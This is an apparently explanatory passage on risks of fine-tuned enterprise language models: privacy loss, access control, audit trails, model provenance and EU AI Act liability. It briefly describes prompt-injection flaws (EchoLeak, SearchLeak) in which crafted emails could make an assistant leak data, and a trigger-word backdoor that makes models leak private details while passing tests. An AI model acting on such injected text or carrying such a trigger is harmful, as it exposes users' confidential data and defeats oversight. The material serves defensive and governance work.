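They also computed a privacy direction for each version from its average activations for safe and leaky answers, much as Han and Takahashi did for safety. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The directions diverged from about layer 25, and their similarity fell to −0.75 in the final layer, while the equivalent directions for common-sense questions stayed closely aligned. This supports the idea that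 fine-tuning selectively damaged privacy. But the final layer is next to the output, so the reversal there may largely reflect the model now giving the opposite answer. The analysis also covers only one small model.

Developers can use the privacy direction to filter training data. The researchers scored each example by how strongly its activations pointed along that direction. The worst examples tended to be personal, emotional exchanges in which the assistant responded with sympathy, and the best were brisk and transactional. Removing the worst tenth of the emotional conversations reduced the loss on PrivacyLens from 24.3 to 14.9 per cent in GPT-4o mini and from 20.4 to 11.1 per cent in GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI does not show customers its models' activations, so the scores presumably came from Llama. The insurer could therefore try the same filter even if it fine-tuned a hosted model.

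Mixing in cautious examples helped less. When they made up half of the data, GPT-4o mini still lost 65 per cent of its accuracy.

Putting proactive examples in the prompt without any training had no significant effect, even with 256 examples. If the insurer only wants its assistant to imitate a certain style of reply, a few examples in the system prompt may be safer for privacy than fine-tuning.

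### One set of weights for every employee

Even an assistant with perfect judgement about privacy could give an employee restricted information if it had no record that the information was restricted. A document system keeps an access control list for each file, which names the people and groups who may open it. Fine-tuning discards these lists. The model's weights combine what it learned from all the files, and it responds in the same way whoever is asking.

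Suppose the personnel department adds 600 pay-review letters to the training data so that the assistant can help write new ones. The letters follow an unpublished rule that underwriters in London earn 12 per cent more than those of the same grade in Leeds. A claims handler, who cannot open any of the letters, asks the assistant to draft an offer to a senior underwriter in Leeds, and it suggests £58,000. When the handler changes the city to London, the assistant suggests £65,000, which reveals the pay rule even though the assistant has not reproduced any of the letters.

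Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* and explain why the usual defences fail. An output filter can detect a bank-card number, but it cannot detect that "£65,000" came from letters the handler may not read. Differential privacy protects single letters, but the rule is a pattern across all 600, and removing names would not remove it.

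Restricted knowledge is also hard to isolate once a model has learned it. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separating it cleanly from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without degrading the model. An instruction in the system prompt is not an adequate substitute. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested control by prompt as a baseline and found it ineffective.

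### Permissions in retrieval

Retrieval avoids much of this problem because software can check a user's permissions before any document reaches the model. Microsoft says its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows users only material they already have permission to view (reported in John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*).

Many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites open to the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. An assistant answering an innocent question can find a list of planned redundancies in seconds, where a nosy employee might once have searched for days. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases of AI agents showing employees information they should not have seen. Zenity sells protection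 against this, and Bargury gave no figures.

Even so, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations in a CoreView survey had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, so it too has an interest in the answer.

Controls such as confidentiality labels can also fail when faulty software does not enforce them. From January 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails marked confidential despite policies that should have stopped it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a code error let the assistant use items in the Sent and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued a fix in February. The emails were in the users'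 own folders, so the error did not in itself show them to colleagues.

EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in June 2025, was more dangerous because it could have let an outsider obtain a company's data. Researchers at Aim Security found that a carefully worded email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose sensitive information without the recipient clicking on anything. *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025) reports that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it before the disclosure and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. A year later, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that could have allowed data theft after a single click.

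An assistant attacked in this way may respect its user's permissions perfectly, because it reads only what the user may read and then passes it to someone else. Bhatt and colleagues therefore argue that software should check everyone involved. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant may use only documents that both can open:

permitted documents = Alice's documents ∩ Bob's documents

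This rule would also have protected the bank customer in the PrivacyLens scenario. The manager's son had no right to open his father's notes, so the assistant could not have used them, however poor its judgement.

The restriction also blocks harmless material. When the insurer's staff write to a claimant, the assistant could not consult internal claim notes that the claimant is not allowed to open, even to check the date of an inspection. Someone would have to copy the shareable facts into a separate record. A company might accept this for letters to outsiders but find it too restrictive for messages between colleagues.

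Even correct permissions cannot stop a model from drawing conclusions. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that models can infer sensitive information by combining fragments that are harmless separately. For example, an employee might be allowed to see a block of meeting rooms booked by the personnel department, an invoice from a firm that helps dismissed workers and a freeze on new laptops. By combining these, an assistant could tell the employee that redundancies are planned, even though no document the employee can read mentions them.

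Another model could be used to catch such cases, but it would lack the certainty of a simple permission check. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter in which a language model checks requests and answers against the user's role. The filter was right 85 per cent of the time on an artificial dataset and, according to the paper, is not ready for use. It could supplement an access control list but should not replace one.

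### Models and adapters for each level of access

For trained weights, Bhatt and colleagues propose that people be allowed to use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. If that data includes the 600 pay letters, only people cleared to read all of them can use the model. This prevents unauthorised access without having to predict what the model might reveal. Microsoft uses a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on company data.

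The difficulty is deciding what to train on. Adding documents usually reduces the number of people who may use the model. When an administrator has not chosen the users, the method looks for a set of documents and a set of people in which every person may read every document, and tries to maximise

number of documents × number of people

Suppose all 3,000 of the insurer's employees can read 20,000 documents, while 400 claims staff can read those and 30,000 more. The company-wide option scores 60 million and the claims option 20 million, so the method would select the first. But the model may need the 30,000 extra documents to be useful. An administrator who knows what the model is for should therefore choose the users first, which also makes the calculation much simpler.

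Separate adapters make the rule more flexible. Jayaraman and colleagues trained one adapter for each security domain, a group of records that require the same permission. The company's login system identifies the user, and the software loads only the adapters that user may access. An adapter cannot reveal pay letters it was not trained on, whatever the user types.

The researchers tested this with two open models of 7 and 8 billion weights. They audited the adapters with membership inference, testing how well they could tell a domain's training records from another domain's when the first domain's adapter was active. On four of the five datasets, the average score was between 0.93 and 1.00, where guessing would score 0.5. This confirms that the adapters held distinct knowledge. The protection comes from keeping each domain's data separate during training.

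People who need several kinds of information are harder to serve. The table compares three methods for a user with access to two domains, using the Llama model and a set of short factual questions. The advantage is the difference in exact accuracy between the right adapter and one trained on other domains.

| Method | How it combines two domains | Advantage of the right adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their effects | 20 points |
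| Merge | Combines the two finished adapters into one | 18 points |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on both sets of data | 59 points |

Averaging and merging make the adapters interfere with each other, so authorised users get worse answers. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains works much better but can require a lot of training, because n domains have up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten departments. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer, but they accept that their methods do not scale well beyond a handful of domains. *DOMBA* points out that in small departments, a separate model for each access level may have too little data to learn much.

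*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that uses a secret key to choose between adapters. Requests with a valid key go to an adapter that can reveal private details, and all others go to one that masks them. LOCKET chose the correct adapter every time in tests on models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. A stolen key would still give access to the private details until the company revoked it, and the system is not designed to prevent misuse by people entitled to a key.

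All of these methods inherit mistakes in the access control lists. If someone accidentally shared the pay letters with the whole company, the letters could end up in an adapter that everyone uses. Correcting the list would immediately stop retrieval from finding the letters, but the insurer would have to retrain the adapter to remove them. Retrieval with checked permissions is therefore usually safer for pay, health and disciplinary records. The insurer can reserve fine-tuning for material that all of the model's users may read.

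### Testing privacy before release

The insurer needs to add a test of contextual privacy to those it already runs before and after fine-tuning, because separate adapters and permission checks do not show whether a model will pass on information that its user may properly see. PrivacyLens offers a useful pattern, in which each scenario specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. The insurer could write scenarios about claimants, doctors, repair firms and its own employees, then have the assistant write the actual message instead of asking it a yes/no question.

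The test should also penalise an assistant for withholding too much, just as a safety test should count false refusals. CIMemories labels some details as necessary for a task and others as inappropriate. A letter to a repair firm needs the customer's address but not the illness mentioned in an earlier claim. The insurer could calculate two rates:

leak rate = inappropriate details shared ÷ all inappropriate details

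omission rate = necessary details left out ÷ all necessary details

Jayaraman and colleagues suggest a different test for permissions, in which an auditor asks the same question twice, once with the credentials of someone who has access and once with those of someone who does not. For the pay letters, the insurer could compare the answers given to a personnel manager and a claims handler. The handler's answers should predict real salaries no better than the base model's answers do.

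A model can still pass these tests and leak later. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models to behave proactively only when a request began with a certain trigger word. The models protected privacy normally without the word and leaked more when it appeared. This matters most when an organisation uses a model or dataset from an unknown source, because a tester is unlikely to guess the trigger. Restricting which files the assistant can open would still limit what such a model could disclose.

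## Why are a customised model's decisions hard to trace?

A customised model's decisions are hard to trace because several organisations each hold part of the information, and some of it changes or disappears within months. A customised model's lineage is the record of the base model, data, settings and later changes that produced it. Without that record, an organisation may not even be able to tell which model made a decision.

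Suppose the insurer rejected a job applicant in March 2026, and in November the applicant asks why. The applicant had been out of work for two years with an illness and suspects this was the reason. In March, the shortlisting prompt asked for "steady employment history". Someone reworded it in May, and in June the insurer retrained its shared adapter to improve letters about burst pipes. The model the personnel department uses in November is therefore not the one that assessed the application.

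### What the insurer needs to recover

| Item | How it can be missing by November |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the base model | The software asked for the model by a general name, which the provider has since assigned to a newer version |
| Adapter | The June adapter overwrote the March one |
| Training data | The team kept the latest dataset but not the one behind the March adapter |
| System prompt | Someone edited it without saving the old text |
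| Retrieved documents | The personnel department has replaced the job description that the model read |
| Settings | Nobody recorded the shortlisting threshold or how much randomness the software allowed |
| Output | The software stored "reject" but not the score |
| Human decision | The file does not show which recruiter accepted the result, or whether that person read the application |

A single gap in the records can make the rest much less useful. For example, if the insurer loaded the March adapter onto a newer base model, the result would be a model it had never used to assess anyone.

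*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar problem at a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the assistant was running, with which prompt and settings, and who approved it. In many real companies, they would have to piece this together from training records, configuration files and old emails.

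### Recording, repeating and explaining a decision

The applicant's question has three parts: what happened, whether the insurer can reproduce the result, and why the model produced it. A good log covers only the first part. It might show that on 12 March a particular model scored the application 41 out of 100, that the threshold was 50, and that a named recruiter accepted the result.

To repeat the decision, the insurer needs a working copy of the March model. Even then, the result may differ, because many systems pick each token at random according to its probability. If the model gave "reject" a probability of 55 per cent and "invite" 45 per cent, a single rerun would contradict the original decision almost half the time, even though the log was correct. The insurer would have to run the application many times and compare how often each decision comes up.

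Explaining the decision requires an experiment because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail can establish the order of events but not that one caused another. To test whether the illness mattered, the insurer could run the March model 20 times on the application with the two-year gap and 20 times without it. If the model rejected the application 16 times with the gap and 5 times without it, the gap very probably affected the result. Repeating the test with the May prompt would show how much the words "steady employment history" contributed.

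If the bias remained, it could not be traced through the experiment to particular examples among the fifty thousand in the training data. Asking the model for its reasons would not be a reliable alternative, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer. An insurer that can no longer run the March model therefore cannot repeat the decision and has lost its best means of explaining it.

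### Why no single party has the whole record

The model's answer depended on several layers of training and instructions. The provider trained the base model and may have added instructions that its customers cannot see. If the insurer bought its recruitment system from a software company, that company may have added its own prompt. The insurer supplied the shortlisting prompt, the training data and the documents. Each company can log its own part, but usually cannot see enough of the other parts to log them.

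*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility for logging what AI agents do. Developers would build the logging tools, and the organisations that use the agents would configure and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them would keep the records consistent.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that covers whether a company's logs identify external AI components and their versions, and whether they contain the full content of each exchange or only metadata, such as the time and the model's name. With metadata alone, the insurer could establish which model answered a request on 12 March, but not what the answer was.

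A model offered for download can also change while its name stays the same. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 repositories, the online folders in which developers publish their models. It counted 524,419 changes to weight files, about ten per repository, though some were presumably first uploads or extra file formats. Two companies that download a model under the same name a month apart may therefore get different weights. Hugging Face gives every saved change its own identifier, so a company can keep track of which version it used by recording the identifier along with the name.

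### Models derived from other models

An organisation may download a model that several strangers have already customised. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Each generation can add new data and new faults. If researchers found a hidden trigger word in a second-generation model, a company using a fifth-generation descendant would need a record of the models in between to know that its own might be affected.

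That chain is often incomplete. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on the site have a named parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found almost the same share in a larger count, and reported that very few models have declared training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered only models with more than 100 downloads, which are better documented.

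| Study | Models covered | What the documentation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | More than 1.5 million on the site | Fewer than 30% name a parent |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | 67.04% have a model card, a page describing the model |
| *Permissive-Washing* | 1,922,385 | 29.6% name a base model; 7.1% name a training dataset |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | 39.35% name a dataset; 16.74% describe technical limitations |

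Some models have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch, so fewer than 70 per cent of models have an unnamed parent. Horwitz and colleagues say in one place that over 50 per cent of models lack a model card and in another that over 60 per cent do, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for two-thirds of models. The two teams' figures may differ because they treated automatically generated cards differently.

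Having a model card is weak evidence that a model is well documented. The median card is about 238 words long, and Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates from one generation of models to the next. Licences also tend to become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the original developer's terms. A company that relies only on the latest card could therefore unknowingly break the original licence.

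### When the provider withdraws the base model

Even with good records, an organisation cannot run experiments on a model that the provider has switched off. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will withdraw fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini along with their base models. If the insurer had used GPT-4.1 mini and an applicant asked in late November, it would have about seven weeks to run any experiments. If it had used GPT-4.1 nano, it would already be too late, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of that model.

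OpenAI announced the January retirements on 14 October, three months ahead. Its published minimum notice for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but an insurer is unlikely to do that for one rejected applicant.

The insurer could also lose its March prompt. If it had moved only the current text out of OpenAI's stored-prompt service before the service closed on 30 November 2026, it would not have kept earlier wording. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers used to test their models, to close the same day. Unless the insurer had exported its test results, it might also lose the evidence of how the March model performed before release.

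Before a model's retirement date, an organisation can rerun disputed decisions, with and without the details that people complain about, and save the answers. Those answers will not help with questions that first come up after that date. Downloaded weights avoid this problem because the organisation can keep running the model. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is cheap to store, although the insurer would also have to keep the software that runs it.

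### Registries and tamper-evident logs

A version registry gives each customised model an identifier and links it to its base model, dataset, prompt and settings. Ojewale and colleagues propose adding human decisions to the same record, including who approved a model and for what purpose, and who allowed any exception to the usual checks. The software could block the release of a shortlisting model until someone had recorded an approval. The insurer could use a registry to look up which model it believed it was using in March, but someone could have changed the entry since.

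A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that almost certainly changes if the data changes. Each entry's code also depends on the previous one:

code of entry n = hash(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

If a manager edited the March entry to claim that a recruiter had read the whole application, the entry's code would change and no longer match the one used in the next entry. The manager could hide this by recalculating every later code, so an auditor or another outsider needs a copy of a recent code for comparison.

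Checking the chain also reveals whether someone has cut it short, as Ojewale and colleagues write, but only with such a copy, because a chain without its last hundred entries still looks valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents, notes that detecting this kind of deletion requires copies on another machine.

The method can also connect records held by different companies. A provider could publish a signed reference to its own log entry, with a code for the model file but no confidential content. An auditor who later obtained the full entry could check that it was the original.

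If the chain is valid and matches a copy held by an outsider, nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received that copy. The entries may still have been false when written, and the software may not have logged every decision. Researchers have also done little to test whether these logs help real investigators. Ojewale and colleagues built a small demonstration, and the drills in *Agent Flight Recorder* used simulated failures and questions the experimenters had chosen.

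### Inventories of components

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences. Erfan and colleagues used an open-source tool to generate one for each of the 97,940 models in their study and scored how complete it was. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, and none was above 68.7. Every list had the required technical fields, but the average score for describing the model's data, limitations and evaluation was only about 6 out of 30.

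Counting filled-in fields overstates the quality of the inventories. Nearly all of them had a description, but only 211, or 0.22 per cent, had a meaningful one. Some fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in every inventory. The tool may have failed to extract these, so the empty fields are weak evidence that no developer had supplied the information.

Some newer tools create the inventory during training and sign it. The signature proves who issued the inventory and that nobody has changed it since. If the inventory includes a hash of the dataset, the insurer can check that a file in its archive is the one listed. Proving that the training run used that file takes stronger evidence, such as a record produced by secure hardware during the run. The insurer also cannot recreate a deleted dataset from its hash.

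### Testing whether one model descends from another

Statistical tests can look for evidence of descent in the model itself when the documentation is missing or doubtful. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed one that requires only the ability to send prompts. It gives the same random prompts to the model under test, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models. The prompts avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue in the same way. For each pair of models, the test calculates

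similarity = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

The suspected parent must be significantly more similar to the tested model than every control is. Suppose the tested model agrees with its suspected parent on 60 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 50 per cent. The standard comparison of two proportions gives

z = (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 7.8

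Chance rarely produces a value above 2, so this would be strong evidence of a special relationship. When there are several controls, each comparison needs stronger evidence because every extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

In trials with more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it named were correct. With more prompts, it found more derived models but also produced more false matches, because unrelated models trained on similar data can resemble each other. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55 per cent in one collection of models and below 10 per cent in the other.

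A company that has both models' weights can use a more reliable test. The internal units in each layer of a model have no natural order, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect the 512th unit in one model to resemble the 512th in an independently trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same order. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and test whether the matches follow the same order.

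Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after being copied from its parent. Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its units, so they developed a second test that withstands shuffling but no longer gives an exact probability of a false alarm. Neither test shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

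*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines several weight-based methods in a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of about 15 gigabytes. The tool identified all 13 parents in its main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With so few cases, its true false-match rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, and it could miss about a fifth of parents. It gives no firm verdict when the evidence is only suggestive. For a model merged from several parents, it can also estimate each parent's share. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles uncertain ancestry by returning a set of likely ancestors instead of a single one.

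The tool's caution is sensible because a false accusation can do serious harm. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the weight patterns of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and no neutral party was able to repeat the analysis. The weight-based tests also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers.

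The insurer could use these tests to confirm that a supplier's model descends from the base model named in the contract, but not to establish which version assessed the applicant in March. With a hosted model, the insurer could adapt the tests by sending the same few hundred prompts every week and saving the answers. If the answers suddenly matched earlier ones less often, that would suggest the provider had changed something.

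### When the log itself becomes a risk

A log detailed enough to give the applicant a full answer would also contain the career history and illnesses of the applicant and everyone else the insurer rejected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that complete logs are valuable targets for attackers. According to *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), making logs tamper-evident also puts the most sensitive data in the part of the system that is hardest to delete from. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for keeping too much information in its logs about people's requests to have their data erased.

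Replacing personal details with hashes protects them less than it seems. There are only about 21,900 possible dates of birth in a 60-year span, so anyone with the log could hash them all in moments and see which one matched. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. But according to *Fixed-Key Typed Audit Programs for Reinterpretation-Resistant, Post-Seal Claim-Local Auditing* (2026), a hash can still link records about the same source even when nobody can reverse it. Encryption also has a weakness, because the organisation under audit usually holds the key and can read everything.

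A common compromise is to separate the permanent record from the sensitive content. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) recommends keeping references and hashes in the log and the content in encrypted storage elsewhere, but acknowledges that this does not fully protect confidentiality. The insurer could keep times, version numbers and approvals in its permanent log. It could keep the application, the retrieved documents and the model's answer in a separate store, encrypted with a different key for each applicant.

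Destroying an applicant's key would then make that person's content unreadable without breaking the log. This works only if nobody can recreate the key. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives its keys from a master key for each period, so a deleted key can be recreated while that master key exists. The paper leaves open whether destroying keys satisfies European data-protection law.

The insurer also has to decide how long to keep the content. If it deleted everything after six months, the March record would be gone by September, two months before the applicant asked. Keeping it longer would help people who complain late but expose everyone else's details to a possible breach for longer.

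The prompts, settings and version numbers reveal little about any applicant, so the insurer can safely keep them for years. The adapter is riskier to keep because it may have memorised details from customers' letters. But if the insurer destroyed the March adapter to meet a customer's erasure request, it could no longer run the experiment that might show the applicant why the model rejected the application.

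## Who is legally responsible for a modified model?

An organisation that modifies a general-purpose model can be liable for harm the model causes, but under European law it rarely takes over the original developer's duties. It becomes responsible much more easily by using the model for a sensitive purpose, such as recruitment, than by retraining it. Contracts can determine who finally pays, but they cannot remove the rights of people injured or unfairly rejected because of the model.

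Suppose the insurer also recruits for an office in Germany, so European Union (EU) law applies to part of its shortlist.

### One-third of the original training compute

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

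The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July. It treats a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier has to use more than one-third as much as the original training did. A common estimate is

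compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

If the insurer's fifty thousand examples average 200 tokens each, they contain 10 million tokens. Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with 70 billion would take

6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the mark is 10²⁵, about 2.4 million times what the insurer used.

When a company retrains all of a model's weights, the number of weights cancels out, so the test roughly compares the amount of text used in retraining with the amount used in the original training. Thomson Reuters continued training its model on 200 billion tokens, which would pass the one-third mark only if the original training had used fewer than 600 billion. Developers of recent open models have typically used many trillions.

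A company that modifies a model but cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original uses a fixed threshold instead, which is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other. Training 30 billion weights on 200 billion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²² operations, just above the lower threshold. If the company knew that the original training had used 36 trillion tokens, its threshold would be about 65 times higher. A company could therefore become a provider simply because it knew too little about its base model.

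A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the base model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for systemic risk and must notify the Commission.

An organisation that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service may not count as its modifier, because the European Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. If the original provider counts as the modifier, the threshold for creating a new model is irrelevant. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original provider's later training is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

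The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission bases its enforcement on them and expects modifiers to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments to the Act did not add a compute test for modifiers, so the one-third figure still comes from the guidelines.

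### Does compute measure the right thing?

The Commission expects a change this large to alter a model significantly and to involve enough new data to justify publishing a summary of it. It also thinks the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to reach it as companies use more compute.

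The test is also easy to apply because a company can estimate its compute quickly, whereas a reliable safety comparison requires repeated training and testing.

But training compute is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning on about 100 harmless examples has severely degraded some models' safety, and a system prompt or relaxed filter uses no training compute. Hacker and Holweg raise both objections in *The regulation of fine-tuning* and describe an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the organisation did not become a provider, neither it nor the original provider would have to assess the new risks.

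A model's training compute also doesn't reflect abilities it inherits from another model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3 per cent of the compute to train.

Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, and Holweg, a management professor at Oxford, would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who a change could harm and how. A modifier could become a provider under either test. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the review, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files might not. Fine-tuning on data known to be heavily biased would make the modifier a provider even if the dataset were small.

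This would catch more dangerous changes, but it would be less predictable. The insurer would have to judge whether its own archive was biased, and might not know until it had measured the recruiters' decisions. Provider status might not help the rejected applicants either. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the insurer would have to document its training data and respect copyright, but not test the shortlist for bias.

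A stricter test is easier to justify for models with systemic risk, because their providers must assess and reduce that risk. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat changing a model's weights to remove safeguards as a substantial modification, however much compute it takes. That part of their proposal would close the most serious gap without affecting most ordinary fine-tuning. The Commission could adopt it without new legislation, because compute is only an indicator and the underlying test already includes a significant change in systemic risk.

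### A new purpose can matter more than new weights

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. It classes some uses as high-risk, including filtering job applications, scoring people's credit, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, arrange human oversight and assess whether the system complies before anyone uses it. The Act calls an organisation that only uses the system a deployer and gives it lighter duties.

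Article 25 makes an organisation the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. Hacker and Holweg think that a personnel department would become a provider if it used ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if someone checked the results by hand. Courts have yet to test this strict reading, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

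On this reading, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system by writing a shortlisting prompt, even without training a model. An exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not apply to systems that profile people, such as one that ranks applicants by their career histories. The insurer's customer desk would probably stay outside the high-risk category if it only answered questions about home insurance.

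If the insurer instead bought a finished recruitment system and used it as intended, it would normally be a deployer. It could still become the provider by putting its own name on the system or modifying it substantially. A modification is substantial if the supplier did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Fine-tuning on the insurer's archive might qualify, unless the supplier had planned for such training and assessed it.

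### Records and postponed deadlines

High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the Act sets minimum periods for keeping two kinds of record.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training data and later changes | Provider of the system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | 6 months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it |

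The documentation should show that the insurer retrained its shared adapter in June, but not necessarily what the model wrote about one applicant in March. For recruitment systems, the Act does not specify that logs must contain the full prompt and answer. If keeping logs for six months were enough for the system's purpose, the insurer could also lawfully delete the March log before the applicant asked about it.

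These duties are not compulsory yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for recruitment and similar uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The high-risk duties will apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a new adapter would count as a change of design. If it did, retraining a biased model to remove the bias might subject the insurer to duties it could avoid by leaving the model alone.

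Another amendment already lets organisations process sensitive data, such as applicants' health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias or unlawful discrimination. The insurer could use such data to check how its shortlist treats disabled applicants, but only after establishing that other data, including artificial data, would not work. It would also have to keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once it had corrected the bias.

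### When a modified model injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and AI. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, but only if the harm is death, personal injury, damage to private property, or the loss or corruption of private data.

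Suppose the insurer's assistant tells a customer with a flooded kitchen to reach into a wet fuse box, and she gets an electric shock. The directive could cover her injury. It would not cover a customer who lost money because the assistant wrongly denied a claim, or an applicant the model unfairly rejected.

An organisation becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. It is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect. Under the previous rules, an injured person had to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can now presume the defect or the causal link in some technically complex cases, so the insurer has a strong reason to keep its test results.

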